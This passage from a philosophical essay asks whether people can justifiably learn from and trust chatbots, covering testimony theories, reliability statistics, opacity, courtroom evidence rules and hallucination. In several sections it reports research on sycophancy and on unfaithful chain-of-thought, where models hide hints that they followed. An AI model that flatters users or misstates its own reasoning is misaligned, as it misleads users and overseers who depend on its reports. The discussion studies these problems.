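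Baggio's human counterexample, which comes from the philosopher Federica Malfatti, is a science teacher called Lilith who privately denies that people cause climate change. She still prepares a seminar from good sources and explains in detail how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Her students may well come to understand the warming. Baggio thinks that Lilith herself doesn't, because she understands the theory but doesn't accept it as an account of the world. He admits that others would say she understands climate change and just refuses to believe in it. In that case, she passed on understanding she already had, so she isn't a counterexample. A language model is a clearer counterexample, if language models understand nothing.

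DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), measures language models against three philosophical accounts of understanding and concludes that they satisfy none of them. DuVall allows that they can still be powerful tools for a person who is trying to understand something, but argues that they can't belong to a group that understands something collectively, because the members of such a group must recognise that they depend on one another.

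Understanding seems harder to pass on than a fact, even between people. Baggio points out that if understanding were just knowing an explanation, anyone who believed a program's barely intelligible explanation would understand the subject, which is too low a standard. Suppose the chatbot's answer includes the explanation that the liver breaks down one of the medicines and the kidneys remove the other, so neither drug slows the other's removal. The woman could repeat this to a friend and understand very little. To understand it, she has to see, for example, that it might not hold for a third drug that the liver also breaks down.

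She has to do this work herself whoever supplies the explanation, so whether the source also understands it probably matters less than one would expect. The explanation still has to be right. It makes more claims than a bare "yes", so more of it can be false, but she can also check more of it.

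## Do you need evidence before believing a machine?

Even if a woman can learn from a chatbot that her two medicines are compatible, she might need some evidence that the chatbot is reliable before she believes it. Philosophers have debated the same question about human speakers since the eighteenth century. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) gives an example in which you ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane, a city you have never heard of. You have no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Anti-reductionists think you may believe her anyway, while reductionists think you should suspend judgement until you have some reason to consider her sincere and competent.

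### Hume and Reid

David Hume, the classic reductionist, wrote in 1748 that reason alone reveals no connection between what people report and what is true. We believe witnesses because, in our experience, people's reports have usually been true. Experience also teaches us when to be suspicious, for instance when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they claim, or insist on it too forcefully.

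C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could gather the evidence Hume's view requires. People have checked only a tiny fraction of what others have told them. They can't appeal instead to humanity's collective experience, because they know about it mainly from other people's reports, and Hume's view is meant to explain why we may believe such reports.

The objection is much weaker for machines. A chatbot is one source rather than all of humanity, and a researcher can ask it ten thousand questions. The woman can't do that, but she can read what the researcher found. She would then rely on a person's word about a machine, which isn't circular unless she also relies on the machine for evidence that people are reliable.

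Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that our trust in testimony is innate, not learned from experience. In 1764 he described two natural tendencies. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth, so strong that even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what people tell us. Reid argued that credulity can't come from experience, because it would then be weakest in small children and grow with age. But children believe almost anything, and adults learn to be more careful.

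Reid's principles of credulity and veracity depend on each other. Believing people by default would be disastrous if they spoke at random, so this default is only as good as speakers' tendency to tell the truth.

### A tendency to please

People clearly extend some of their credulity to chatbots, but it is less clear that chatbots have anything like veracity, the tendency to tell the truth. Reid thought telling the truth takes no effort, because people just say what they believe, whereas lying needs a motive. A language model picks up a similar tendency from its training text, which was written by mostly truthful people.

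Training on human ratings can also teach a chatbot to agree with its users even when the evidence is against them, because people often prefer answers they agree with. Researchers call this sycophancy. Schneider's *Chatbot Epistemology* describes a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked the models for feedback on arguments, mathematics and poetry, first without the user's opinion in the prompt and then with it. The feedback tended to shift towards that opinion, although the work was the same.

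Those models are long out of date, and current ones may not show the effect to the same degree. But the problem still existed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

Sycophancy is worse for Reid's argument than ordinary error. Reid thought God had designed people's tendency to tell the truth and their tendency to believe others to fit together. Developers also fit chatbots' answers to people, but partly by rewarding whatever people approve of. When raters can't check the answers, this favours the ones people are inclined to believe, whether or not they are true. People's readiness to believe therefore helps shape what they are told.

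Sycophancy doesn't make every answer suspect. If the woman types "Can I take these two together?", she gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with. Asking "It's fine to take these two together, isn't it?" is riskier. Reid accepted that experience restrains credulity, and a user who has heard of sycophancy can learn to ask neutrally. But knowing how to phrase the question is already the kind of evidence about chatbots that reductionists ask for, and if believing by default is safe only for people who have such evidence, it is hardly a default.

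### Intelligible words and rational sources

Tyler Burge defends a default that rests on the nature of reason rather than on human psychology. According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what she understands someone to present as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives the argument in three claims:

1. Speech and writing indicate thought.
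2. Thought indicates a rational source.
3. One can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

The hearer doesn't have to know this argument. It explains why she has a right to rely on her ability to understand speech, without first reasoning about the speaker.

Rational people sometimes lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's special interests. A liar may be serving his own interests, but he sets one function of his reason against another. Hearers may presume that a speaker isn't doing this unless they have a special reason to suspect it. Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts this defence of it, because something can have a function and still usually fail to perform it. For example, a rabbit's danger detection may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep rabbits alive.

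Chatbots cause a different problem, starting with the step from words to thought. That step was safe as long as nearly all fluent and relevant prose came from someone who was thinking. Anyone who agrees with Cappelen and Dever that chatbots think can say the step is still safe. Burge's argument isn't limited to human beings, and Graham notes that it would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob.

Those who deny that chatbots think can reply that the thought behind a chatbot's sentence belongs to the people who wrote the training text. But those writers never vouched for the new sentence, and a sentence pieced together from sensible writing can be just as intelligible when it is false.

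Burge also ties the default to normal conditions, which on Graham's reading are roughly the conditions in which people learned to understand language. Someone who has left those conditions without noticing keeps her entitlement as long as she has no reason to think anything has changed. So a patient who mistakes a language model on the telephone for a pharmacist may be entitled to believe what she hears. A woman who knows she is typing to a chatbot may not be, even if the same system gives both of them the same sentence. Defeaters often work this way, though it seems hard on the better-informed person.

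Burge discussed machines in a 1998 paper on computer proof. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, places it in a series of papers in which Burge defended the claim that beliefs based on other people's words can sometimes be justified a priori, meaning that the justification doesn't derive from sense experience. By 2011 Burge had come to think that the hearer's perception of the words always contributes something to the justification, though he kept the Acceptance Principle (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* defends the a priori status of such proofs against two worries: that the program may contain errors, and that relying on it involves empirical claims about computers.

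Burge's default suits a proof program better than it suits most machines, whatever one thinks about the a priori. The programmers chose rules that lead only from truths to truths, so if the program and the computer work properly, the conclusion is true if the axioms are. A mathematician can regard the output as reasoning that people designed and a machine carried out. No such rules produce the chatbot's sentence about the two medicines. When a chatbot passes a sum to a calculator program, that part of its answer is closer to the proof program's output.

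### Reductionism for machines

Elizabeth Fricker denies that hearers may believe just anyone, because we "know too much about human nature" for that. On her local reductionism, a hearer needs grounds for thinking that *this* speaker is sincere and competent on *this* subject, and must keep watching for signs that he isn't. The hearer doesn't have to justify trust in testimony as a whole, which Hume seems to require. The grounds are often easy to find. For example, people normally know where they grew up, and a stranger who says he grew up in Spokane has little reason to lie about it.

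This background knowledge is about people, and it can mislead when the source is a chatbot. Someone who gives the exact title of an article about a drug has normally seen the article, but a chatbot may give the title of an article that doesn't exist. The hearer also can't watch a chatbot for a blush or a nervous laugh. Contradiction is the most useful of Hume's warning signs here, since the woman can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Fricker's demand is therefore harder to meet for machines, because the hearer starts out knowing less about the source.

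Grindrod (2019), in *Computational beliefs*, argues that users need positive reasons to trust machines, whether or not they need them to trust people. A computational belief is a belief formed from the output of a machine-learning algorithm, such as the belief that there is a traffic jam ahead because Google Maps shows one. Beliefs from web pages that a search engine finds don't count, because people usually wrote the pages. Grindrod classes computational beliefs with beliefs from instruments, in Sosa's sense, and argues that they are justified only if the user has some reason to think the app reliable. The user needn't go through this reasoning each time she checks the traffic, as long as her other beliefs support it.

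Part of the argument is that Coady's objection doesn't apply, because users can find out whether an app is reliable. Apps behave more stably than people and don't intend to mislead. This was reasonable for the apps of 2019, most of which did one job, but it is much harder to judge how reliable a general chatbot is.

Grindrod also denies that Burge's default extends to apps. Telling the truth is arguably part of belonging to a community of rational beings, and apps don't belong to one.

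An example is supposed to confirm this. An app appears on Bertrand's phone and displays a message that someone in California has read his paper but wasn't particularly impressed. Bertrand has no explanation of how the app works, no assurance that it is accurate, and no clear sign that it comes from a big company with a good record. Grindrod thinks Bertrand has no default justification for believing the message, which seems right. But an anti-reductionist can agree, because the example contains defeaters. The app arrived uninvited, and it is hard to see how any app could detect a distant reader's opinion. An unknown app that showed the temperature outside would be a fairer test, and intuitions about that case are much less clear.

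### What evidence can a user have?

Grindrod lists several reasons a user might have for trusting an app: her own past use of it, the maker's claims, a friend's recommendation, or the thought that nobody would have released it if it didn't work. She might also trust it because of published tests.

Her own experience is a good test of Google Maps, because a driver soon finds out whether the traffic jam is there, but a poor test of advice about medicines. If the woman takes both tablets and feels fine, she has learned little, since a dangerous combination may harm only some of the people who take it. She can compare the chatbot's answers with a pharmacist's or a leaflet's, but then she is relying on other people's word. She would also need many comparisons, because a source that is wrong one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of getting twenty independent answers in a row right (0.9²⁰).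 Schneider warns that upgrades may make a system more erratic, so the record she built up before an upgrade may not hold after it.

Published tests use far more questions than she could, but she has to take the researchers' word for the results and find a test that covers her kind of question and her version of the chatbot. The study by Ceylan and colleagues, for instance, is little evidence about a chatbot that searches the web.

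The maker of a system knows the most about it but also has the strongest interest in praising it, and Hume counted such an interest as one reason to doubt testimony. Grindrod points out that if Google advertises an app as 98% accurate, this gives a user a reason to believe the app only if she trusts Google's claim. The assumption that nobody would release an unreliable product is an even weaker reason to believe chatbots, since companies have released them with warnings that they make mistakes.

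How much a friend's recommendation counts as evidence depends on what the friend has checked. If ten friends all admire a chatbot because it writes well, their recommendations are hardly better evidence than one friend's. Schneider thinks internalists would want the user to understand how the system reached its answer, or at least to rely on an expert who does, but the expert's opinion would also be testimony.

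Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, most people trusted their chatbot more than the company that built it. This may be rational, because they may have found its answers useful for years. But if their only evidence on a question is the company's word, they have no better reason to trust the chatbot than to trust the company.

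So most of the woman's evidence about chatbots and medicines is further testimony, much of it from the vendor. Reductionists about machines can accept this, because they can agree with Reid that people deserve trust by default and with Grindrod that machines don't, and then learn about machines from people. But a vendor's praise for its own product doesn't deserve the same default trust as a stranger's remark about Spokane. Someone who instead agrees with Hume about people also needs evidence about the testers.

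### How much one report is worth

Bayes' theorem shows what the evidence would have to establish. Take a system that sorts pairs of medicines into "safe" and "unsafe". Let *p* be the probability that the woman's pair is safe before she consults the system. Let *h* be the probability that the system outputs "safe" if the pair is safe, and *f* the probability that it outputs "safe" if the pair is unsafe. Once she has seen the output "safe", the probability that the pair is safe becomes

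*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose *h* is 95% and *f* is 10%. If 800 of 1,000 pairs like hers are safe, the system outputs "safe" for 760 of them and for 20 of the 200 unsafe pairs. Of those 780 "safe" outputs, 760 are correct, so her probability that the pair is safe rises from 0.8 to about 0.97. If only half of such pairs are safe, 475 of 525 "safe" outputs are correct, and her probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.90.

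A reductionist requires her to have evidence about *h* and *f*, or at least evidence that *h* is much larger than *f*. An anti-reductionist lets her assume that *h* is much larger until she has evidence against it. Neither view can supply *p*, which depends on the medicines. It is higher for two tablets that doctors often prescribe together than for two unusual ones.

The hardest input to find is *f*, and a single accuracy figure doesn't reveal it. When 80% of the pairs are safe, the system just described gives the right output 94% of the time. A more permissive system that outputs "safe" for every safe pair and for 30% of the unsafe ones also scores 94%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the same number for both. But when only half of the pairs are safe, a "safe" from the permissive system is right about 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the first system. A system that always outputs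 "safe" has equal values of *h* and *f*, so its output gives her no reason to change her confidence that a pair is safe.

Sycophancy would also affect *f*. Suppose that *f* rises from 10% to 40% when a user makes it obvious she hopes for a yes. With *p* at 0.5 and *h* unchanged, her probability after a "safe" output is only about 0.70. If she assumes without evidence that *f* is low, she risks trusting the output too much.

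### Trust that comes before evidence

*Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) replaces the search for reasons with a different starting point, taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares some propositions to the hinges of a door. One example is "The earth has existed for a very long time." A geologist has to take this for granted to treat a layer of rock as evidence of anything in the distant past, so such evidence cannot support it.

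Coliva argues that trust has to come before any check of whether a source is trustworthy. A child learns by believing adults, and only later acquires the language and methods to ask which adults are worth believing. Trust in this basic sense is a stance of unquestioning reliance that people can take towards their own memory, a textbook, a climbing rope or Google Maps, often with only a rough idea of how the thing works. It doesn't involve goodwill or a readiness to feel betrayed.

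This makes it easier to understand how anyone can trust a machine. In a 2026 talk at the UC Irvine conference, Coliva argued that accounts of trust modelled on relations between people have serious difficulty explaining how trust in AI is possible. In *Hinges and AI* (2026), Coliva also separates trust in AI from AI's trustworthiness, and holds that current discussions of AI are really about trustworthiness.

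Hinge trust describes well how people come to rely on a chatbot without deciding to, but it doesn't give the woman a reason to think the chatbot's answer about her medicines is true. She also doesn't need to trust a chatbot before she can check anything, because she could read leaflets and question pharmacists long before she had one. A child who learns from a chatbot how to look things up would be in a different position, because the methods he later used to test it would partly come from it.

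People can also use something without trusting it. Coliva's example is someone who drives a car she knows to be faulty because she has no better way to travel. She is knowingly taking a risk, not relying on the car to work properly. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answer with no pharmacist to ask may be doing the same, and needn't believe the answer.

Coliva allows that when the stakes are very high, it may be advisable to start with neither trust nor distrust, and to trust a source only after establishing to a reasonable degree that it is trustworthy. A reductionist would give the woman much the same advice. If there is a pharmacy at the end of her street, following that advice takes a ten-minute walk.

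## Can trust in an opaque system be warranted?

If the woman skips the pharmacy and acts on the chatbot's answer, she relies on a system whose workings she can't follow and even its builders can't fully follow. Critics often object that nobody should *trust* such a system. Whether they are right depends on what trust is, because most philosophers think it involves more than reliance.

### Trust and reliance

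Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between people we trust, who can betray us, and things we rely on, which can only disappoint us. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed, but if her brother promised to wake her and didn't bother, she can hold it against him.

Katherine Hawley used commitment to explain the difference between trust and reliance. To trust someone to do something is to think they have committed to it, and to rely on them to keep that commitment. Kant's neighbours are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, but he had never committed to walking, so he wouldn't have let them down by staying in.

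C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that doesn't require the trusted thing to be an agent. It is an unquestioning attitude, much like Coliva's basic trust, and people can certainly have it toward chatbots. But Koskinen points out that being able to feel trust in an object doesn't settle whether one is justified in relying on it. For example, a climber may rely on a frayed rope without question and still not be justified in doing so.

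Chatbots make this attitude easy to acquire. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe how ChatGPT in 2023 called itself "I", displayed its answers word by word as if someone were typing, and paused in a way that felt like thinking. People tend to trust chatbots more when they seem more human, but none of these features has much to do with accuracy. When one of the authors asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, it answered 1802, about three centuries too late.

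Duncan Pritchard argued in 2026 that generative AI isn't a candidate for the trust people place in one another, because it doesn't present anything as its own belief. If he is right, calling a chatbot untrustworthy is a mistake, just like calling a thermometer insincere. His argument assumes that such systems lack understanding, which Cappelen and Dever deny. Even if the assumption is correct, his conclusion is only about trust between persons, so a user can accept it and still ask whether she is justified in relying on a chatbot's answer.

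### Testing what nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Bathroom scales are opaque to most people, but they could learn how scales work. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. Humphreys argued in 2009 that scientific computer simulations had already become essentially opaque to people because they were too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

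A chatbot is opaque to the woman partly because she hasn't studied machine learning and the company keeps many details secret. If she took a course and the company published everything, the chatbot would still be opaque, because even a developer who can inspect every parameter can't follow how billions of them combine to produce one sentence.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results anyway. Their view, computational reliabilism, builds on Goldman's reliabilism. As Koskinen reports it, scientists may rely on a simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results, even though nobody can follow each step. The evidence can come from four sources:

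- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program carries out the intended calculation correctly, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers vary the assumptions, or use a different model, and see whether the result stays the same.
- **History.** They look at where people have used the method before, and whether it succeeded or failed.
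- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the model and its results make sense.

These sources must be reliable, because a test with a wrong answer key can't show whether a method is reliable. Computational reliabilism is stricter than Goldman's reliabilism, since it requires scientists to be able to show that their method is reliable. This requirement answers BonJour's counterexample of Norman the clairvoyant, because Norman would have to test his power before relying on it.

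In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to machine learning. He now holds that a reliable algorithm is one that people have specified, coded, used and maintained with the help of reliability indicators, such as formal methods, performance metrics and the competence of experts.

Medicine gives some support to the view that people can be justified in trusting a system without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and they were justified in doing so because they could observe what it did. Observation is a weaker basis for trusting a general chatbot, because it has far more uses than aspirin and its developers keep changing it, while aspirin stays the same from one year to the next.

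### Reliable on which questions?

Goldman's theory left open which type of process to assess, and computational reliabilism has the same problem. Suppose researchers test a chatbot on 1,000 questions about pairs of medicines. It correctly answers 891 of the 900 questions about patients with healthy kidneys and 70 of the 100 about patients with kidney failure. The company can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy, but a woman with kidney failure should expect 70% accuracy on questions about patients like her.

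The class of questions most like her own seems the right one to consult, but the narrower the class, the less evidence there is about it. If only ten of the test questions had concerned kidney failure, the chatbot might have got them all right by luck. Perhaps nobody has tested it on a question about her two medicines, for someone her age, in her wording.

Deciding which past cases are relevant to a new one is what statisticians call the reference-class problem, and it also affects human experts. A surgeon's overall success rate may differ from their rate for the operation a patient needs. But we know a good deal about which differences matter for people. A pharmacist who answers a question sensibly won't give a dangerous answer just because the customer misspelled "ibuprofen". We know much less about which differences matter for a language model, so it is harder to decide which of its past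 answers are relevant.

Koskinen describes a small, round, psychedelic patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. Anyone could print it and put it in a scene, and image classifiers would then label the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it and whatever the lighting or camera angle. A classifier with an excellent record on ordinary photographs could still fail this way, because no ordinary photograph contained the patch. Once researchers knew about the weakness, they could take it into account, though they still didn't fully understand why the patch worked so well.

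The second difficulty is that chatbots change. After an update, earlier test results describe a system that people no longer use. Search adds another source of change, since the answer then depends on what is on the web that day. Randomness isn't itself a problem, because testers can still measure how often a system answers a question correctly, such as in 95 of 100 runs.

Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to remember users' histories for years, adapt to their preferences and keep learning without retraining. Two people using the same app might then get answers from significantly different systems, so a test of one system would be weaker evidence about the other. Marchal and colleagues also criticize existing tests of factual accuracy for mostly using fixed sets of questions, and they want tests of whether a system keeps its knowledge consistent as the facts change. For example,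 a system that learns Leo XIV is the new pope should also revise its answers about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

This limits what computational reliabilism can justify, but doesn't refute it. A hospital can stick to one version of a model, use it for one task and retest it after every update. Someone who asks a consumer app about her medicines usually doesn't know which version of the model she is using, let alone how well it did on questions like hers.

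### Someone to answer for each step

Koskinen thinks that testing, however thorough, leaves out something science depends on. Her argument develops Hardwig's point about experts who depend on one another. Roughly, it runs:

1. Scientists have to use colleagues' results that they lack the time or expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues in the moral sense, and if institutions such as training and peer review keep that trust in check.
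3. They may use instruments they don't understand, because someone else does understand them and takes responsibility for them.
4. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works.
5. So scientists who use such a system depend on something that the accepted account of trust in science doesn't allow for.

She thinks Durán and Formanek describe current practice well, but objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing and ignore responsibility. Since she finds the arguments for trust in science convincing, she concludes that we don't yet have a satisfactory account of AI-based science. She doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using AI or that its results are unreliable.

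One of those arguments, from Torsten Wilholt, concerns value judgements. Someone building a program to detect tumours has to balance missed tumours against false alarms. Scientists have to trust their colleagues to strike such balances acceptably, but it makes little sense to trust an image classifier to do so.

But the fourth premise demands a lot. With aspirin, nobody could answer for each step by which it relieved a headache, but researchers could answer for the trials. They could say whom they had tested, what they had measured and how often something went wrong. The makers of a tumour detector can likewise report how many tumours it misses and how many false alarms it raises, and a hospital can decide whether those error rates are acceptable without understanding how the detector works. This gives scientists people they can trust, in the full moral sense, to have tested the system honestly,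 though not to understand it.

Koskinen partly answers this. If a classifier labels a seagull a toaster, a scientist will notice. If it makes an equally bad but less obvious mistake that nobody has tested for, there may be no one able to notice. With a traditional instrument, by contrast, the designer can often work out where it will fail. This difference seems to be a reason to test more widely and rely on the results more cautiously, but not a reason to think that nobody can responsibly rely on them.

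Others reply that human minds are opaque too. The philosopher Andy Clark notes that people rely on their memories without monitoring how memory works, so he thinks a tool can become part of someone's mind without such monitoring. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand more transparency of automated decisions than human decision-makers could provide. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept opaque thoughts as *justifications*. A chemist may think of a structure in a dream, but she has to support it with evidence that others can examine. When an AI system's output is itself the evidence, there may be no independent support to examine.

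How good this answer is depends on what counts as public support. "The classifier found a tumour, and it was right on 97% of similar scans" is a justification that anyone can examine and dispute. It doesn't explain why *this* scan shows a tumour, but people also believe a positive pregnancy test without knowing why it came out positive. Koskinen would presumably want somebody to understand how the test works, and for pregnancy tests somebody does. So the disagreement is over whether good statistical evidence about a method is enough, or somebody must also understand the method.

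Eamon Duede argues that opacity is harmless when a system only suggests a hypothesis, which scientists then test by other means, and Koskinen agrees. The woman can use a chatbot this way too, by asking it to suggest questions for the pharmacist.

### What explanations add

One way to explain a system whose steps nobody can follow is to build a second, simpler model that imitates its results and is easier to understand. But Koskinen notes that while the original system stays opaque, nobody can guarantee that the simpler model shows how the original actually reached a result.

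Another approach is to read the reasoning steps that many language models write out. Researchers call these steps faithful if they reflect what drives the answer. Marchal and colleagues report that current models can instead produce a plausible explanation for an answer that was already fixed.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, using pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time. At least one of the two arguments must have gone wrong, and the consistent leaning towards one answer suggests the models were finding reasons for it rather than reaching it by reasoning. This happened in about 13% of the pairs with GPT-4o mini, but in only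 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

The same Claude model did much worse in another experiment. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

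How faithful a model's reasoning is depends heavily on what one tests. A model can easily follow a hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have different rates.

An explanation can help the woman in two ways. It might tell her how the chatbot arrived at its answer, which would help her judge how reliable it was, but only if the explanation is faithful. It might also give her reasons to think the answer is true, and these can be good reasons even if they played no part in producing the answer. If the explanation cites a line in the official leaflet, she can read the leaflet, and if the line is there, it supports the answer however the chatbot came to cite it.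 Koskinen makes a similar point about scientists, whose justification for a claim needn't resemble the thinking that led them to it.

A reader may trust the first kind of explanation without doing the checking that the second kind allows. A long, orderly list of steps looks like careful work, but it is poor evidence of care if the steps are unfaithful.

### Conditions for a product and for a court

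Marchal and colleagues propose three conditions for trusting an AI system as a source of knowledge. The first is that its makers can demonstrate its *competence*. The researchers want agreed minimum standards for each subject, and tests supervised by experts, before companies release a system widely. A competent system should also distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse.

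The second condition is *falsifiability*. The system should provide an audit trail showing its evidence, the tools it used and how it vetted its sources, and specify what would make its conclusion false. An answer such as "You can take these together unless you have kidney disease" meets a small part of this condition, because it names a case in which the advice would be wrong. Meeting it fully requires the system to report its reasoning faithfully, which Marchal and colleagues acknowledge current systems don't reliably do.

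The third condition is *epistemically virtuous behaviour*, which means that the system is truthful, acknowledges the limits of what it knows, and revises its answers when the evidence changes. This condition concerns only behaviour, so a system can meet it whatever goes on inside it. They concede that existing systems tend to be overconfident and pursue accuracy only as a means to something else. For example, a model may check that a citation exists because its training rewarded that check.

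In "Machine Testimony" (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth considered much the same problem in American courts. She argued that some machine outputs resemble testimony because their value as evidence depends on whether the source is credible. The law tests human witnesses for dishonesty, unclear language and poor judgement. Roth identified parallel dangers in machines, which may be false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound. A speedometer set to read high is a mild example of falsehood by design. She proposed safeguards against these dangers, including rules for how people design and operate a machine, access to it for the opposing side before trial, and warnings to juries.

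Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the standard for human experts in federal courts. It isn't clear that the rule applies when a party offers a machine's output without an expert, for instance through a witness who only operated the machine. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a proposed Rule 707 for public comment to close this gap. After reading the comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted it. Under the new draft, a party offering an AI output would have to show that the output will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

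The draft's explanatory note lists questions for judges to consider. Does the training data represent the people in the case? Has anyone validated the system in similar enough circumstances? Can others reproduce or audit the output? Have evaluators independent of the developer tested the system, and can the opposing side get access to it? The second question is an instance of the reference-class problem. Judges can't solve that problem in general either, but they can hear both sides argue about whether the tests were similar enough.

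Under the note, a court should also usually find that a party hasn't shown a method to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The party can overcome this if an expert explains how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This is close to computational reliabilism, but it adds a person who answers for the evidence. Koskinen would welcome that addition, though the expert understands the training and the tests but doesn't understand each step.

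The draft rule and the DeepMind conditions match on competence but differ on explanations. Marchal and colleagues want the system to explain its conclusions, while the court wants people to explain the system. The court's approach is safer for now, because models' stated reasoning has often turned out to be unfaithful. The draft has no equivalent of epistemic virtue and, according to its note, no full substitute for cross-examination, which lets a lawyer expose a careless or dishonest human expert in front of the jury. The opposing side can still point to the system's inconsistent outputs, and the judge can warn jurors not to assume an output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

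Deciding which machines need this treatment has been difficult. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence except output from simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains. The American Association for Justice, a national bar association, objected that the draft could still catch location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, but defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which arguably includes a smart thermostat. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts who met the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

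Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to release the revised draft for another round of comment until technical experts had reviewed it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version would take effect for more than three years. In November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

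The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes using existing hearsay law, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside court. The committee doubts that this law applies to AI, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports his finding that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.

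## Can you know something from a source that sometimes makes things up?

A court can ask for a system's error rate before a jury sees its output. The woman with two medicines has only one answer, from a chatbot that is usually right but sometimes confabulates. If the answer is true, she may have learned something, or she may just have been lucky. To tell which, it helps to know when and why chatbots confabulate.

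### Why chatbots confabulate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn from examples. They also seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it comes up so often. But a less famous person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and nobody can work it out from the name, because birthdays follow no pattern.

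Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model that has completed only its first stage of training will get many such facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors. In their proof, the model is also used to sort statements into valid ones and errors, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Apart from some small corrections, the model's error rate when it produces statements is at least twice its error rate when it sorts them. If nothing in the training text separates a person's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates, the model will often sort the dates incorrectly, and so it will often give a wrong date when it states the birthday.

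To estimate how many facts are like this, they borrow an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that her next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen yet. Similarly, the facts that occur once in a training text indicate how many it leaves out. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the model's error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

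*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, and *N* is the number of examples. If *s* is 20% and *N* is a billion, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so the model's error rate on birthdays is at least about 19% minus *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, is a rough measure of how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The first stage of training keeps *δ* small, because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. (An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and "I don't know" answers.)

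The theorem is about facts with no pattern. Whether two drugs interact is less arbitrary, since it depends on things like which enzymes break them down, and a model may learn some of this. The exact title of an article about the two drugs is more arbitrary, like a person's birthday.

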